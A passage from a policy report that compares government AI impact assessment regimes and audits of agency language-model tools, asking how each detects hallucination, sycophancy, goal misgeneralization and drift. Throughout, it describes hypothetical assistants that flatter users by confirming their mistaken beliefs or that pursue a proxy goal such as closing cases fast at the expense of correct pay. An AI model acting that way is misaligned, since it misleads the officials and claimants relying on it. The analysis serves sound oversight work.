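Of the five, only the Australian tool produces anything like Canada's risk tiers. For each category of risk, the official rates the likelihood and the consequence, and a matrix converts the two into a single rating. An agency that rates every risk low can generally skip the later sections on reliability, fairness and other subjects.

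The method avoids two weaknesses of the Canadian score. Officials rate "inherent" risk, the risk before they add new safeguards, so a promise of future audits cannot lower the rating. They should also be clear about the assumptions and uncertainties behind a rating, whereas a Canadian official who doesn't know an answer selects the option with the lowest score.

Rating likelihood also brings in error rates, which Canada's score leaves out. An Australian official could give a worse rating to a tool that is often wrong than to one that rarely is. But the rating is a judgement, and the official need not measure anything at this stage. Someone who has tried the assistant ten times and liked every answer will probably rate errors as rare. Yet an assistant that is wrong 5% of the time would still give ten correct answers in a row about 60% of the time.

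The American rules have a single threshold. An agency must apply all seven practices to a high-impact system unless it waives some, and M-25-21 requires none of them for any other system. Classification therefore matters more than a change of tier does in Canada, where a system that drops from Level III to Level II still needs a peer reviewer. In the EU, the legislature has decided which purposes are high-risk, and the answers in the assessment do not change a system's category.

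The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard template* has two "tiers", which provide different levels of detail for different readers and do not measure risk. FRAIA has no score either. In its last part, the team discusses which rights the algorithm affects, how seriously, and whether the aim justifies the interference. That discussion is better suited to deciding whether the agency should monitor claimants' spending than to finding out whether an assistant gives the right deadline.

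### What they ask about false answers

Hallucination gets the most attention of the four failures, usually as a matter of accuracy or performance. M-25-21 has the strictest requirements. Before launch, agencies must run tests that reflect "expected real-world outcomes". If they cannot see the source code, model or data, they must test another way, and OMB's first example is "querying the AI service and observing the outputs". So even if its vendor keeps the model secret, the benefits agency has to put questions to the assistant, or send test data to the vendor and get the results.

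OMB does not say how many questions the agency should ask, who decides whether an answer is right, or how many wrong answers are too many. The reference to real-world outcomes should at least rule out a test made up of questions about office hours, since claimants mostly ask about money and deadlines. OMB also lists "inaccurate or misleading" outputs as a source of risk, which gives testers some idea of what to look for. Its separate memorandum on buying language models, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), comes closer to naming hallucination. Under it, models "shall acknowledge uncertainty" where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory (quoted in Government Executive, 2025).

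The Dutch form, FRAIA, has the most direct questions about error. It asks how accurate the algorithm is, what criteria the team used to judge this, how the team tested it and how often it is wrong. An official could hardly answer honestly without giving a number or admitting that nobody has one. The form suggests measuring false positives and false negatives, which suits an algorithm that flags suspicious claims. A language model that states the wrong appeal deadline has made neither kind of error, so its team would have to choose its own measure. FRAIA is a guide for discussion, so no outside body requires the number.

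Article 27 by itself requires only that the public body describe how and for how long it will use the system, who is likely to be affected, "the specific risks of harm" to them, the arrangements for human oversight and what it will do if the risks materialise. However, the public body must take account of information from the system's provider, and other parts of the Act require the provider to test a high-risk system against metrics chosen in advance and to state its accuracy in the instructions for use. The assessment could therefore contain a real measurement, taken from the provider's tests.

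The usefulness of that measurement depends on whether the provider tested the product with the agency's own documents and instructions. But if the benefits agency built its own staff tool on a rented model, it might count as the provider under the Act. It would then have to run the tests itself, a much heavier duty than Article 27 imposes.

The British template has a field for the model's performance and others for risks and how the team reduces them. A team could fill the performance field with an error rate from a thousand test questions, or with a statement that staff found the tool helpful in a trial. In Australia's 2024 draft, agencies were to outline any concerns from test results or, if they had not tested yet, what a test plan should consider. The final tool has a section on reliability and safety and probably keeps this arrangement. If so, an agency could complete the section with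 a plan and no results.

Naming generative AI makes little difference to what the assessments cover. M-25-21 includes it in the definition of AI and tells agencies to write a policy on acceptable use of generative AI, but the seven practices are the same for every technology. The Australian guidance gives "generative AI" as an example of how to describe the technology. This helps readers tell a chatbot from a spam filter, which is difficult with Canada's form, but leads to no extra questions about the chatbot's output. FRAIA came out the year before ChatGPT, and its main technical distinction is between algorithms that learn from data and algorithms that follow rules people wrote.

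### Sycophancy and the wrong goal

Neither sycophancy nor goal misgeneralization appears by name in M-25-21, Article 27 or FRAIA, and the British and Australian instruments have no question aimed at either. A sycophantic assistant could pass the American test if the agency's testers worded every question neutrally.

Sycophancy also undermines OPM's reading of "principal basis". Kupor's argument depends on the official's judgement being independent of the AI's output. But if an officer's suspicion of a claim has shaped the staff tool's summary, the officer may read the file with that summary in mind and agree with it. The officer would then have reviewed the record, as the guidance requires, but not independently. If an agency relied on that review to class the tool as not high-impact, M-25-21 would not require the agency to test for this problem.

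The American wording again comes closest to addressing goal misgeneralization. Agencies must update their impact assessments using "target variables that anticipate real-world outcomes". A target variable is the quantity someone measures as a sign of success. Given this phrase, a careful reviewer might question whether submitted applications are a good measure of the benefits assistant's success, but the phrase does not require a test on cases where submitting a form would harm the claimant.

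OMB addresses a related problem in its procurement advice, warning in a footnote that a model can learn "spurious correlations" that make it look accurate in tests but worsen its performance in real use. OMB advises checking that vendors have not trained on the test data. This would help with an inflated test score, but the assistant's fault came from conversations in which every claimant happened to qualify, so it could persist even if the test data were entirely new.

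### When agencies must look again

The American rules are strongest on drift. Agencies must conduct "testing and periodic human review" after launch, where feasible, and must design the monitoring to detect "changes to an AI system after deployment" as well as changes in the context of use or the associated data. These requirements cover the vendor's new model in June, the clerk's edit to a guidance page and the arrival of self-employed claimants with harder questions. But OMB doesn't say how often agencies must test and review, and an agency short of staff could use the words "where feasible" to justify doing less.

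M-25-21 also calls for reassessment after a "significant modification", which is an update that changes the AI's impact enough to make earlier evaluations, training or documentation misleading. On its own, this rule would be circular, because nobody can tell whether the June replacement has made the March test results misleading without repeating the test. The monitoring duty avoids this problem because it applies whether or not anyone has classed the change as significant.

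In Australia, officials should revise their earlier answers when "data sources, functionality, user groups or other project elements change". This list is better than Canada's examples of significant modifications because it clearly covers new documents and new kinds of claimant, and a replacement model would count as another project element. But officials can revise their answers without running the system again. An official could record in July that the vendor had supplied a newer model and leave the reliability rating unchanged.

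The EU assessment applies to the first use of a system. After that, the public body must update the assessment if it considers that any element "has changed or is no longer up to date", which depends on the body noticing the change. Other articles help by requiring the body to monitor the system according to the provider's instructions and the provider to collect information about performance after sale. British teams describe how they maintain and review a tool and are expected to keep the record current. FRAIA includes questions about how the agency will evaluate and audit the algorithm in use but sets no timetable.

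The table below sums up the wording. "Test required" means someone must run the system in a way that would ordinarily reveal the failure, even if the rule doesn't name it. "Asked in words" means the official must address the matter but could do so without running the system.

| Regime | Hallucination | Sycophancy | Goal misgeneralization | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: M-25-21, high-impact AI only | Test required | Not asked | Not asked | Test required |
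| UK: ATRS | Asked in words | Not asked | Not asked | Asked in words |
| EU: Article 27 assessment | Asked in words | Not asked | Not asked | Asked in words |
| Netherlands: FRAIA | Asked in words | Not asked | Not asked | Asked in words |
| Australia: AI impact assessment tool | Asked in words | Not asked | Not asked | Asked in words |

Some of these entries are debatable. A stricter reader could downgrade the American entry for hallucination, because an agency could comply with a test that measures something else, such as speed. Counting the provider's tests could justify upgrading the European entry. It would be hard to justify changing any entry in the sycophancy column.

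### What the public can see

A test helps outsiders only if they can learn the result, and the American rules are much weaker on this point. Agencies must publish an annual inventory of their AI uses, but M-25-21 does not require them to publish the impact assessments or the test results. For high-impact systems in full use, OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) includes the question "Has pre-deployment testing been conducted for this AI use case?" The answer is multiple choice, and there is no field for what the tests found. Agencies also answer multiple-choice questions about whether they completed an impact assessment, had an independent review or set up monitoring. The only open-ended question about risk in this group is what the potential impacts are and how the agency identified them. An agency whose assistant got 60 out of 100 test questions right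 could therefore submit the same entry as one whose assistant got 95 right.

Many language model tools need even less. Agencies may report some common uses collectively, including writing first drafts, summarising long reports and searching for agency information with "a knowledge retrieval system". Much like the benefits assistant, such a system finds passages in documents and uses them to respond. Agencies must report each high-impact use individually, whatever the technology, so the principal-basis test also determines how much the public learns.

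Agencies must also publish summaries of waivers. A chief AI officer can waive any of the seven practices, including testing, if following it would increase risks overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The summary must give the justification, so a reader could at least learn that an agency had excused a system from testing and why.

The purpose of the UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is publication. The OECD counted 125 records after the government had met its commitment to publish records for all the relevant tools it had identified in departments by March 2025. The Government Digital Service's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) describes the responsible team's plans to extend the requirement to more public bodies and to assess whether the existing records achieve what the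 team intended.

The EU comes closest to what Metcalf and colleagues meant by a forum, because it is the only one of the five regimes in which an outside regulator automatically receives each assessment. A public body must send its completed assessment to the national market surveillance authority, which can investigate and order changes. It must also put a summary of the findings in an EU database, most of which is public. The authority does not have to approve the assessment before the system goes into use, so a poor assessment may go unchallenged for some time.

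Dutch agencies can link a completed assessment from the national algorithm register, but FRAIA does not require them to publish it. Australian agencies must publish a general statement about how they use AI, but need not publish individual assessments.

### Scoring answers or requiring tests

Canada scores an official's answers, and the score determines which safeguards are required. In the United States, the official makes a single judgement about whether the system is high-impact. If it is, the agency must take a set of steps that include testing the system before and after launch. Australia's approach is closer to Canada's, though its ratings rest more on judgement and less on points.

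The best argument for scoring is that agencies don't have time to test everything. Suppose an agency has 40 AI tools and a careful evaluation of each takes one person two weeks. Testing them all would take 80 weeks, and vendors would have replaced many of the models by then. A questionnaire might take an afternoon per tool and identify the eight that could do the most damage, which the same person could then test in 16 weeks. New South Wales, an Australian state with its own framework, has adopted this reasoning. Its spreadsheet tool is meant to determine the right level of oversight "automatically" and could speed up approval of low-risk systems, according to the iTnews article *NSW gov to make AI risk assessments less "subjective"*.

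A score also makes it harder for an agency to reach the judgement that suits it. Two officials who give the same answers get the same tier, and an outsider with the published answers can check the sum. If some weights are wrong, a legislator can identify them. The phrase "a principal basis" can't be checked this way, and it is interpreted by the same agency that would have to do the extra work. An agency can also start scoring before there is a system to test, while it can still decide not to buy one.

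The argument for requiring tests is that an official can only report what somebody already knows. An official could answer every question on a scored form truthfully while the assistant gives claimants the wrong appeal deadline. A tester who asked the assistant about the deadline and looked up the rule would find the error within a minute. A requirement to observe outputs also stays useful longer than a list of questions written for earlier software, because testers can query any system that answers questions and read its replies.

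The American version of this design has gaps that a determined agency could use. Pilots are exempt if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer certifies them, but even a short pilot of a public chatbot might reach thousands of people. Agencies must still apply the practices to a pilot "where practicable", and let people opt in or out when possible. The larger gap arises before any of the seven practices apply, when an agency classifies its system. If it classes an assistant as not high-impact, it has no duty under M-25-21 to answer any questions about it, whereas a scored form must be completed for every system in scope, including those that turn out to be low-risk.

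For these four failures, requiring tests is still the stronger design, because a tier calculated from untested answers can be wrong in the cases that matter. Scoring is better for first deciding which systems evaluators should spend time on. A government can do both, and Canada already does so in a weak form, since its departments must do some testing and monitoring at every level.

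## What published filings say about language model systems

Canadian departments publish completed AIAs on the federal Open Government Portal, so outsiders can check how officials answered the questionnaire. Four of the published filings cover tools that write text. Two of these tools assist pay advisers at Public Services and Procurement Canada, one summarises disability claims for Veterans Affairs Canada, and one prepares reports on employers who want to hire foreign workers. The full questionnaire for the older pay tool gives a figure for the time saved but no error rate. The departments' public descriptions of the other three tools give neither figure.

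A search of the portal finds these four because the departments wrote about summaries, advice or an "AI-generated report". It would miss a language model that a department described only as automation, so there may well be more.

### Many register entries, few assessments

The government's AI Register covers far more systems. In the Government of Canada's *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government* (2025), the minister responsible called it an important step in building public trust. Officials assembled the first version, which the government describes as a "minimum viable product", from AIAs, access to information requests, answers to parliamentary questions and other existing records. The law professor Teresa Scassa, in *Canada's proposed AI Register*, calls it "a pretty rough set of data" meant to start a conversation. Even so, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's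 *Question Period Note* (2026) suggests answering a question about AI in the public service by citing the register as the way the government provides transparency.

In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) analysed all 409 entries. They first counted the systems by user, developer and stage of development. Then they coded the descriptions using a framework that separates the algorithm from the bureaucratic process around it and from the discretion of the staff who use it. One author did the initial coding, and all four refined the codes in discussion without calculating how often they agreed. Their counts are therefore more reliable than their findings about themes. The table gives some of their percentages, with approximate numbers of systems calculated from them.

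| Feature of the system | Share of 409 entries | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Designed for government employees | 86.3% | 353 |
| In development | 44% | 180 |
| In production | 39% | 160 |
| Developed in-house | 43.3% | 177 |
| Developed by an outside vendor | 38.1% | 156 |
| Uses personal information | 21.4% | 88 |
| Data practices not specified | 24.4% | 100 |

The entries come from 42 organisations, although the federal government has more than 200. Even those 42 may have left out some important systems. Das and colleagues found no entry under the name Chinook, a tool the immigration department has used to process visa applications.

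Language models are clearly common in the register, but it is hard to say how common. Das and colleagues present the systems' capabilities as a word cloud and name natural language processing, large language models and generative AI as the ones departments report most often, but they do not count the systems that use each. Departments describe capabilities in their own words, so counting the language model systems would mean reading all 409 entries and deciding whether each search tool or chatbot uses a language model.

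Published assessments are much rarer. Das and colleagues noticed few completed AIAs among the entries. They also cite a separate register of automated government tools, from the Starling Centre at Western University, in which only 4% of 303 tools had a public government assessment, or about 12 across all types of tool. So federal departments almost certainly have many more language model systems than published AIAs for them, though the exact ratio is unknown.

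Das and colleagues interpret the shortage as a gap between the requirement and what departments do. That probably explains some of it, but the directive covers only systems that make or support an administrative decision, and many of the register's tools help staff translate, write code or search documents. A coding assistant does not need an AIA. AgPal Chat probably doesn't need one either. The Government of Canada's *AI Strategy for the Federal Public Service 2025-2027* describes it as a generative AI tool that helps farmers find funding. It draws on a website about more than 400 government programs, so it closely resembles the invented benefits assistant. A farmer who relied on a wrong answer could miss a grant, yet the nearest example in the scope guide, a chatbot that directs clients to websites, is exempt. Outsiders can't tell an exempt system from one whose assessment is overdue unless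 each department records whether the directive applies to the system and why.

The register contains little about how the tools fail. Das and colleagues found that some departments acknowledge doubt by calling a system a pilot or an experiment, others stress its accuracy or reliability, and a third group mentions no risks or limitations. They also report that developers built Science-GPT with subject experts, partly to limit hallucination. By contrast, the department behind ProteBee, another generative tool, has a numerical target for speed, which is to cut analysis time by at least 50%.

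### How the pay assistant reached Level II

Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA)* for the older pay tool shows how a complete set of answers adds up to a score. The department wanted an assistant to help clear a backlog of pay cases, many of which stem from problems with Phoenix, the federal pay system. It began with "acting" cases, in which an employee has temporarily filled a higher-paid job, that were more than 365 days old. The Government of Canada's portal lists the filing as released in April 2024 and modified in March 2025.

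Software first extracts the relevant account data. The assistant compares the data with job aids, directives and collective agreements, then writes a summary with recommendations. In the department's example, it warns a pay adviser that the salary in an employee's data doesn't match the collective agreement's salary for that employee's grade. The adviser reviews the analysis, corrects any errors and decides what to do.

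The filing lists a raw score of 54, a mitigation score of 38, a current score of 46 and a tier of Level II. The 2024 edition of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's questionnaire allowed a maximum of 126 raw points and 46 mitigation points. With those maxima, the arithmetic works out:

- Raw score: 54 ÷ 126 = 43%, which is in Level II.
- Mitigation: 80% of 46 is 36.8, so 38 points earn the 15% deduction.
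- Current score: 0.85 × 54 = 45.9, which rounds to 46, or 36% of 126. This is also in Level II.

The points for individual answers show which subjects mattered.

| Subject of the questions | Points in the filing |
|---|---|
| Project and its risk profile | 8 |
| Algorithm | 0 |
| Type of decision and its impact | 15 |
| Data | 31 |
| Total | 54 |

The form's two scored questions about the algorithm were whether it would be a trade secret and whether the process would be difficult to interpret or explain. The department answered no to both. No answer in the filing earned more than four points. At four points each, two yes answers would have raised the raw score to 62, or 49% of the maximum, and the score after the deduction to about 53, or 42%. The system would still have been in Level II, and the department would have had no additional duties.

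Ticking images and videos as a type of input added four points to the department's score, although its description of the input data mentions only information from Phoenix and, in future, a case management tool. Saying that the system needs data from a device connected to the internet or a telephone line added another four. Together, these answers added as much to the score as the worst possible answers about the algorithm would have under the same assumption.

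### A recipe and a closed system

The department explains how the assistant works by comparing its algorithms to "a recipe the AI follows", with steps that have to happen in a certain order. This describes ordinary computer programs well, and it may be accurate for parts of the assistant, such as the database queries that gather the pay data. But if a language model writes the summaries, no programmer wrote the steps by which it chooses each word, and the process is difficult to explain by any usual standard.

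The filing does not identify the technology, but other documents strongly suggest that it is a language model. Public Services and Procurement Canada describes a pilot "Virtual Assistant" for Pay Centre cases that offers "natural language conversations with document references", and the Government of Canada's portal lists "generative" among the keywords for that record. The federal AI strategy calls the tool the Human Capital Management AI Virtual Assistant and describes its purpose as processing backlogged pay cases. The group that completed the AIA is also called Human Capital Management. All of these documents therefore very likely concern the same system, although none names the model or its vendor.

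Two weeks after the filing's release, Public Services and Procurement Canada (2024) announced that it had briefly tested a tool called mPersona with pay advisers and had stopped using it. The testers gave it public documents, such as collective agreements, and no personal information. The department does not connect mPersona with the assistant in the filing. If mPersona was part of the prototype, the assistant that advisers use now has a different core from the one the department first assessed.

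The department also says it will use information within a "closed system", which the form defines as one with no connections to the internet, an intranet "or any other system". That answer earned one mitigation point. Elsewhere in the filing, the department says the assistant will interface with other IT systems and need input from a connected device. The department may have meant only that the data would stay on government networks, which could be true, but by the form's definition the published answers contradict each other.

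A careful reader can easily find contradictions like this, and software could easily flag them. Flagging them would make the filing more consistent but would not show whether the assistant quotes the right salary.

### A figure for speed

The department reports that the assistant has cut "touch time", the time an adviser spends on a case, by 22% on average for acting cases in the backlog. To get this number, somebody must have timed real or simulated work with the tool. The same trial could have produced an error rate with little extra work. Pay questions often have one correct answer in a document such as a collective agreement, which gives the salary for each grade and step. A tester could have compared each recommendation with the agreement and counted the mismatches.

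The 22% reduction probably comes from a trial on synthetic data, meaning artificial records made to resemble real ones. An earlier version of Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA)* describes the assistant working on synthetic data, and the later version describes it processing production data from actual cases, yet both report the same reduction. Old pay cases can contain missing entries and exceptions that nobody thought to put in an artificial record, and there is no sign in the later filing that the department measured again after the change.

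The move from artificial to real cases did not change the raw score of 54 or the current score of 46 either. Only the mitigation score changed, from 37 to 38, and both values clear the threshold for the deduction. On a strict reading, this move is one of the most important changes to the system, because it replaces trial conditions with those of actual use, but the tool's tier and listed duties stayed the same.

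The department rated the effects of a decision as likely reversible and most likely brief, because staff can amend an incorrect transaction. An adviser who notices a wrong salary before approving it can fix it in minutes. But the tool exists because pay cases have gone unresolved for more than a year. The Government of Canada's *Integrated strategy for human resources and pay* (2025) reports that 130,000 cases were more than a year old in October 2025, even after that number fell by 76,000 in twelve months. If the adviser misses an error, the employee may have to wait in that backlog.

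The rating for economic impact is harder to defend. The department chose "little to no impact" and explained the choice by discussing operational savings and better service. It did not mention the economic interests of public servants whose pay is wrong, although it had said earlier in the form that the clients were particularly vulnerable. A higher rating would have changed little, since moving from "little to no" to "moderate" on these questions adds one point.

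Level II also permits more than the department said it wanted. The filing describes advisers making every decision, but its list of requirements for Level II includes the sentence "Decisions may be rendered without direct human involvement." In its later progress report, the government says it aims to automate the processing of new, simple cases and expects the assistant to support 160,000 transactions by June 2026. The directive would call for an updated AIA if the tool went from advising on cases to processing them by itself. The progress report also gives a payroll accuracy of 98.4%, but this figure covers the whole government's payroll and doesn't measure the accuracy of the assistant's recommendations.

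Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for its Machine Learning Workload project uses the same version of the form, 0.10.0, for a conventional system. That system looks for employment insurance claims in which a recalculation would not change the benefit. Its errors are easy to define because staff can recalculate a random sample of the claims it selected and count those in which the benefit did change. A single summary from the pay assistant can be wrong about a salary, a start date, a union deduction or the rule that applies. Its department would have to decide what counts as an error before counting them, and the form had no question about this.

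### Three newer summary tools

The newer pay tool is the Compensation Virtual Assistant, whose AIA dates from March 2026. Public Services and Procurement Canada describes it as a search tool that checks advisers' questions against approved policies and generates "clear, structured summaries", with links to the original documents. It is almost certainly a language model, because it writes new text in response to questions, though the department doesn't use the term in its description. The department was "launching production" of the tool at the time, so test results should already have existed.

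Links are a safeguard against hallucination because an adviser can open the document and check the summary. They work less well when the tool retrieves the wrong document. If it answers a question about one group of employees from another group's collective agreement, the link will work and the passage will match the summary, but the advice will be wrong. An experienced adviser would probably notice, but one short of time may look only at the highlighted passage.

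The Claim Summary Tool at Veterans Affairs Canada affects people more directly. It scans an application for disability benefits and the supporting medical and service records, then gives the decision maker a structured summary. In its February 2026 description of the AIA, the department says that the summary links to the source documents and that the tool does not learn from personal information. Again, the department says only that the tool uses AI. A language model would suit the task, but older software could also produce the summary by extracting dates and diagnoses into a template.

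Veterans Affairs Canada says that employees always review the information and make the final decision. According to its *Claim Summary Tool* page, the department may finalise an application more quickly if the summary clearly supports a favourable decision. Otherwise, the decision maker reads the entire file before deciding. The department confirms in its published questions and answers that the quicker route does not include a full manual review of all the documents.

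This arrangement is sensible when a summary leaves evidence out. A veteran whose key medical report is missing from the summary should not lose the claim for that reason, because someone would have to read the full file before refusing it. The arrangement offers less protection when a summary invents or misreads evidence in the veteran's favour, since nobody has to read the full file before approving a claim. Such an error costs public money rather than a veteran's pension, and the department may reasonably prefer it, but it is still a hallucination that the review process would rarely detect.

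Unlike the other departments, Veterans Affairs says it tested the tool's effect on decisions by comparing those made with and without the summary. It concluded that the summaries were accurate and reliable. This is a better test than a vendor's benchmark because it covers the whole deployment, including the people who use the tool. However, the department's answer doesn't give the number of cases or the rate of agreement.

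Even a high rate of agreement could mislead. If 80 of 100 test applications deserve approval, staff who approved everything because of a useless tool's summaries would still match a full review in 80 cases. Given how the department uses the summaries, the more informative number would be the share of quick approvals that a full review would have refused. Comparing decisions also misses false statements that did not affect the outcome. These could matter if someone reads the summary again later, since it becomes part of the veteran's official file.

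The fourth tool belongs to Employment and Social Development Canada. An employer who wants to hire a foreign worker may first need a labour market impact assessment (LMIA), a finding that the job needs a foreign worker. The department's *LMIA Summary of Information* (2025) describes an "AI-generated report" that collects details such as the employer's address, the wage on offer and any compliance problems or allegations. The AIA dates from September 2025, and the Government of Canada's portal lists its release on 2 October. Of the four tools, this one shows the weakest evidence of using a language model, because ordinary software could gather these facts and insert them into a standard report.

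The rule for staff is stricter than at Veterans Affairs. Officers must independently examine all the relevant information before they decide, whatever the report contains. If the report attributed another company's violation to an applicant, an officer who followed the rule would find the mistake in the original records. But the report is supposed to help officers identify the key factors quickly, and it saves less time when they repeat its work. Das and colleagues class the tool among systems that shape what officers do next, even though the department says the tool makes no decisions. An officer may well follow the rule and still pay the most attention to whatever the report lists first.

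### The four failures in the filings

The table below compares what the departments wrote about each failure. It covers the full questionnaire for the older pay assistant and the portal descriptions for the other three tools, along with the department's public pages for Veterans Affairs. "Named" means that the department acknowledged the possibility in any words, "safeguard" means that it described a measure that could prevent or reveal the failure, and "absent" means that it did neither. A fourth label, "measured", was available for any failure reported with a figure.

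| Tool | Hallucination | Sycophancy | Goal misgeneralization | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay backlog assistant | Named; safeguard: advisers check for errors | Absent | Absent | Safeguard: log of changes and record of versions |
| Compensation Virtual Assistant | Safeguard: links to documents | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Claim Summary Tool | Named; safeguard: links, and full review before refusal | Absent | Absent | Named; safeguard: continued testing and monitoring |
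| Labour market summary | Safeguard: officers examine the sources | Absent | Absent | Absent |

None of the 16 cells is labeled "measured". The comparison of decisions at Veterans Affairs comes closest and would qualify if the department published the result. The label "named" is generous for the two hallucination cells that have it, because the departments wrote about errors or accuracy in general and did not use the word "hallucination".

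Every safeguard the table lists against hallucination depends on staff noticing the error. The departments give no figure for how often staff do. As an invented example, suppose the pay assistant makes a mistake in 10% of summaries and advisers catch four out of five. Then 2% of cases still go wrong, or 3,200 of the 160,000 transactions the government hoped to support. If advisers catch only half, 8,000 go wrong. The real rates could be far better, but a department needs both to know how much its human check helps.

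Sycophancy may rarely arise in the Claim Summary Tool and the labour market report, which seem to start from a file and give the user little chance to offer an opinion. It could arise more easily in the older pay assistant, which holds conversations. An adviser could mistakenly write that an employee's acting pay obviously ended in March and ask the assistant to confirm it. The filing contains no test of how the assistant responds in such cases, and the adviser would check the answer with the same mistaken belief.

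Goal misgeneralization is also absent from the filings, but the pay filing gives a reviewer reason to ask about it. The department describes the assistant's primary objective as helping advisers close cases faster, and its one performance figure measures time. Employees need the right pay. Speed and correct pay usually go together, and the department says it weighed speed against accuracy and quality. Nothing in the filing suggests that anyone trained the assistant to favour closing cases. A reviewer could still have asked for results on cases where the quickest way to close the file would leave the employee underpaid.

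The pay filing is stronger on drift than the newer descriptions. The department promised to log every change to the model and the system, to record which version supported each decision and to keep change control records. It earned two points for each promise. However, the filing does not include a repeated test, so someone would have to discover a fault some other way. Veterans Affairs promises to keep testing but does not say how often, or what result would make it stop using the tool.

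Four tools are too few to support a percentage for the whole government, particularly since the departments' own descriptions determined which tools turned up. Departments that describe their tools most fully may also be the most careful. An "absent" entry shows only that the department did not write about the failure in these documents. Staff may have tested for it and kept the results internal, as Veterans Affairs did with its figures. It is equally uncertain whether the safeguards exist. The pay assistant was in the design phase when the department said it would keep a log, and the filing does not show whether the log exists.

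The quality of the answers varies as well. In the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground*, Deshaies, a federal official whose team advises agencies on their assessments, said that AIAs had improved over five years but acknowledged that they are not all equally good. He suggested that they tend to be more robust when an agency works with his team, which is optional. Better answers alone might have removed the contradiction about the closed system. But a department can complete every scored part of the form, receive a tier and publish the result without giving an error rate, as the pay assistant's department did.

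### Similar tools, different labels at the US Department of Veterans Affairs

The watchdog for the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) examined how the department treats two chat tools, VA GPT and Copilot Chat (VA Office of Inspector General, 2026). The department had not identified either tool as requiring the minimum risk practices for high-impact AI. Its leaders compared the tools to search engines and emphasised that users are responsible for how they use the answers.

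The comparison with a search engine doesn't hold for hallucination. A search engine lists pages that other people wrote, so the user can see where a statement comes from. A chat tool writes a new statement, which may not appear on any page. Making users responsible is reasonable when they can easily check the answer, but less reasonable when a clinician has asked for a summary because the record is too long to read.

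The department did identify another tool, Ambient AI Scribe, which produces clinical documentation. According to the VA Office of Inspector General, it works much like prompts for clinical documentation. So two clinicians could use a language model to write the same kind of note, one with the dedicated product and the other with the general chat tool, and the full set of safeguards would apply only to the dedicated product. Any difference in risk between the notes would depend on how well each tool writes and how carefully each clinician reads, neither of which can be judged from the product's label.

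The department requires an AI impact assessment and a risk mitigation plan before use of any tool labeled high-impact. A department official told the Air Force Times that the department continuously monitors these tools and discontinues any that it cannot bring into compliance. The newspaper found that some entries in the public inventory include test results or measured outcomes, while others have only a basic description of the tool's function and the rules that apply to it.

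## What audits and studies of assessors found

Auditors can check an agency's paperwork against the rules, or they can ask its system questions and check the answers. Recent audits of the US tax agency, the US Department of Veterans Affairs and a Queensland transport department mainly checked paperwork. They found missing assessments, undocumented tests and weak monitoring, but their main findings do not include an error rate for any language model. Canadian auditors put six questions to the chatbot run by Canada's tax agency, and it got four wrong. Neither method shows whether filling in an assessment form leads officials to change a system. The evidence on that is thinner and comes from the officials themselves.

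### Tests without records at the US tax agency

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) uses AI for hundreds of purposes and has not yet assessed the risks of some of them, according to *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* (Cohn, 2026), which reports on an audit by the agency's watchdog, the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA). TIGTA examined how the IRS was applying M-25-21, the White House memorandum that requires impact assessments and testing for high-impact AI. Targeted News Service gives the audit's title as *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Practices* and its date as 24 September 2026.

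Assessments existed for at least some of these systems, but Bracken (2026) reports in *Data documentation for IRS's AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* that only one of the five cases the auditors describe had documents explaining how staff had tested it. The other four had no testing documents. Yet program managers and data scientists told the auditors in interviews that they had been checking the quality of their data. The managers responsible accepted that better records would probably improve decisions about risk, but they had not made writing them a priority.

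Staff seem to have done some of the checking but left it off the form. The usual worry about questionnaires is the opposite, that officials will describe safeguards that don't exist. Someone who read only the four assessments would conclude that nobody had checked anything. The interviews provide only the staff's word that they had, and neither source shows how many errors the checks found.

The checks were also narrower than an evaluation. The agency said they established whether the data were of good quality and suited to the purpose. The benefits agency could likewise confirm that every guidance page was current and still have an assistant that tells claimants they have 60 days to appeal when the page gives 30.

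Missing records are most damaging when an agency is trying to detect drift. If the benefits agency's tester had left in May and taken the March results with her, the agency would have had nothing to compare with the July score of 80. The IRS could realistically face this problem. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that staff cuts had left the IRS without enough skilled employees to support its AI tools or develop new ones.

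GAO also found that the agency's inventory of AI uses was incomplete. Auditors who choose cases from an inventory will miss any system it omits, so the systems with the worst paperwork may be the least likely to be audited.

The IRS agreed with TIGTA's recommendations and promised to complete impact assessments for "currently deployed high-impact AI use cases as of November 2026". It isn't clear whether November is the deadline for completing the assessments or the cutoff for which systems need one. Either way, some systems were in use without a complete assessment months after the memorandum's April 2026 deadline.

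It is unclear how many of the five cases, if any, involve language models, because the IRS uses AI to select tax returns to examine as well as to answer taxpayers' questions. The audit is good evidence that an assessment can leave out the testing behind it, but it isn't evidence about hallucination.

### Shared prompts at Veterans Affairs

The audit of VA GPT and Copilot Chat is directly about language models. M-25-21 did not require impact assessments for these chat tools because the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) had not classed either as high-impact. The department's inspector general (VA OIG) therefore had no assessment to review, so its reviewers interviewed officials and looked at how staff used the tools.

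VA OIG's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026) found much of its evidence in an internal application where staff share prompts, the instructions a user gives to a chat tool. The application held 135 prompts, 79 of them clinical. Most of the clinical prompts the reviewers sampled were for drafting notes or summarising a patient's care. VA gives clinicians general training, but nobody centrally vets the prompts or evaluates what they produce.

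An assessment completed before launch would have had difficulty catching this even if VA had required one, because prompts are part of a language model deployment and staff keep writing them after the official signs the form. Suppose a nurse shares a prompt that asks the tool to summarise a record and explain why the patient is ready to go home. A sycophantic model might list the reasons and play down last night's fever, and every colleague who copied the prompt would get a summary with the same slant. VA OIG does not describe such a case, but it cites research in which the way users write prompts played a critical role in errors that could affect diagnosis.

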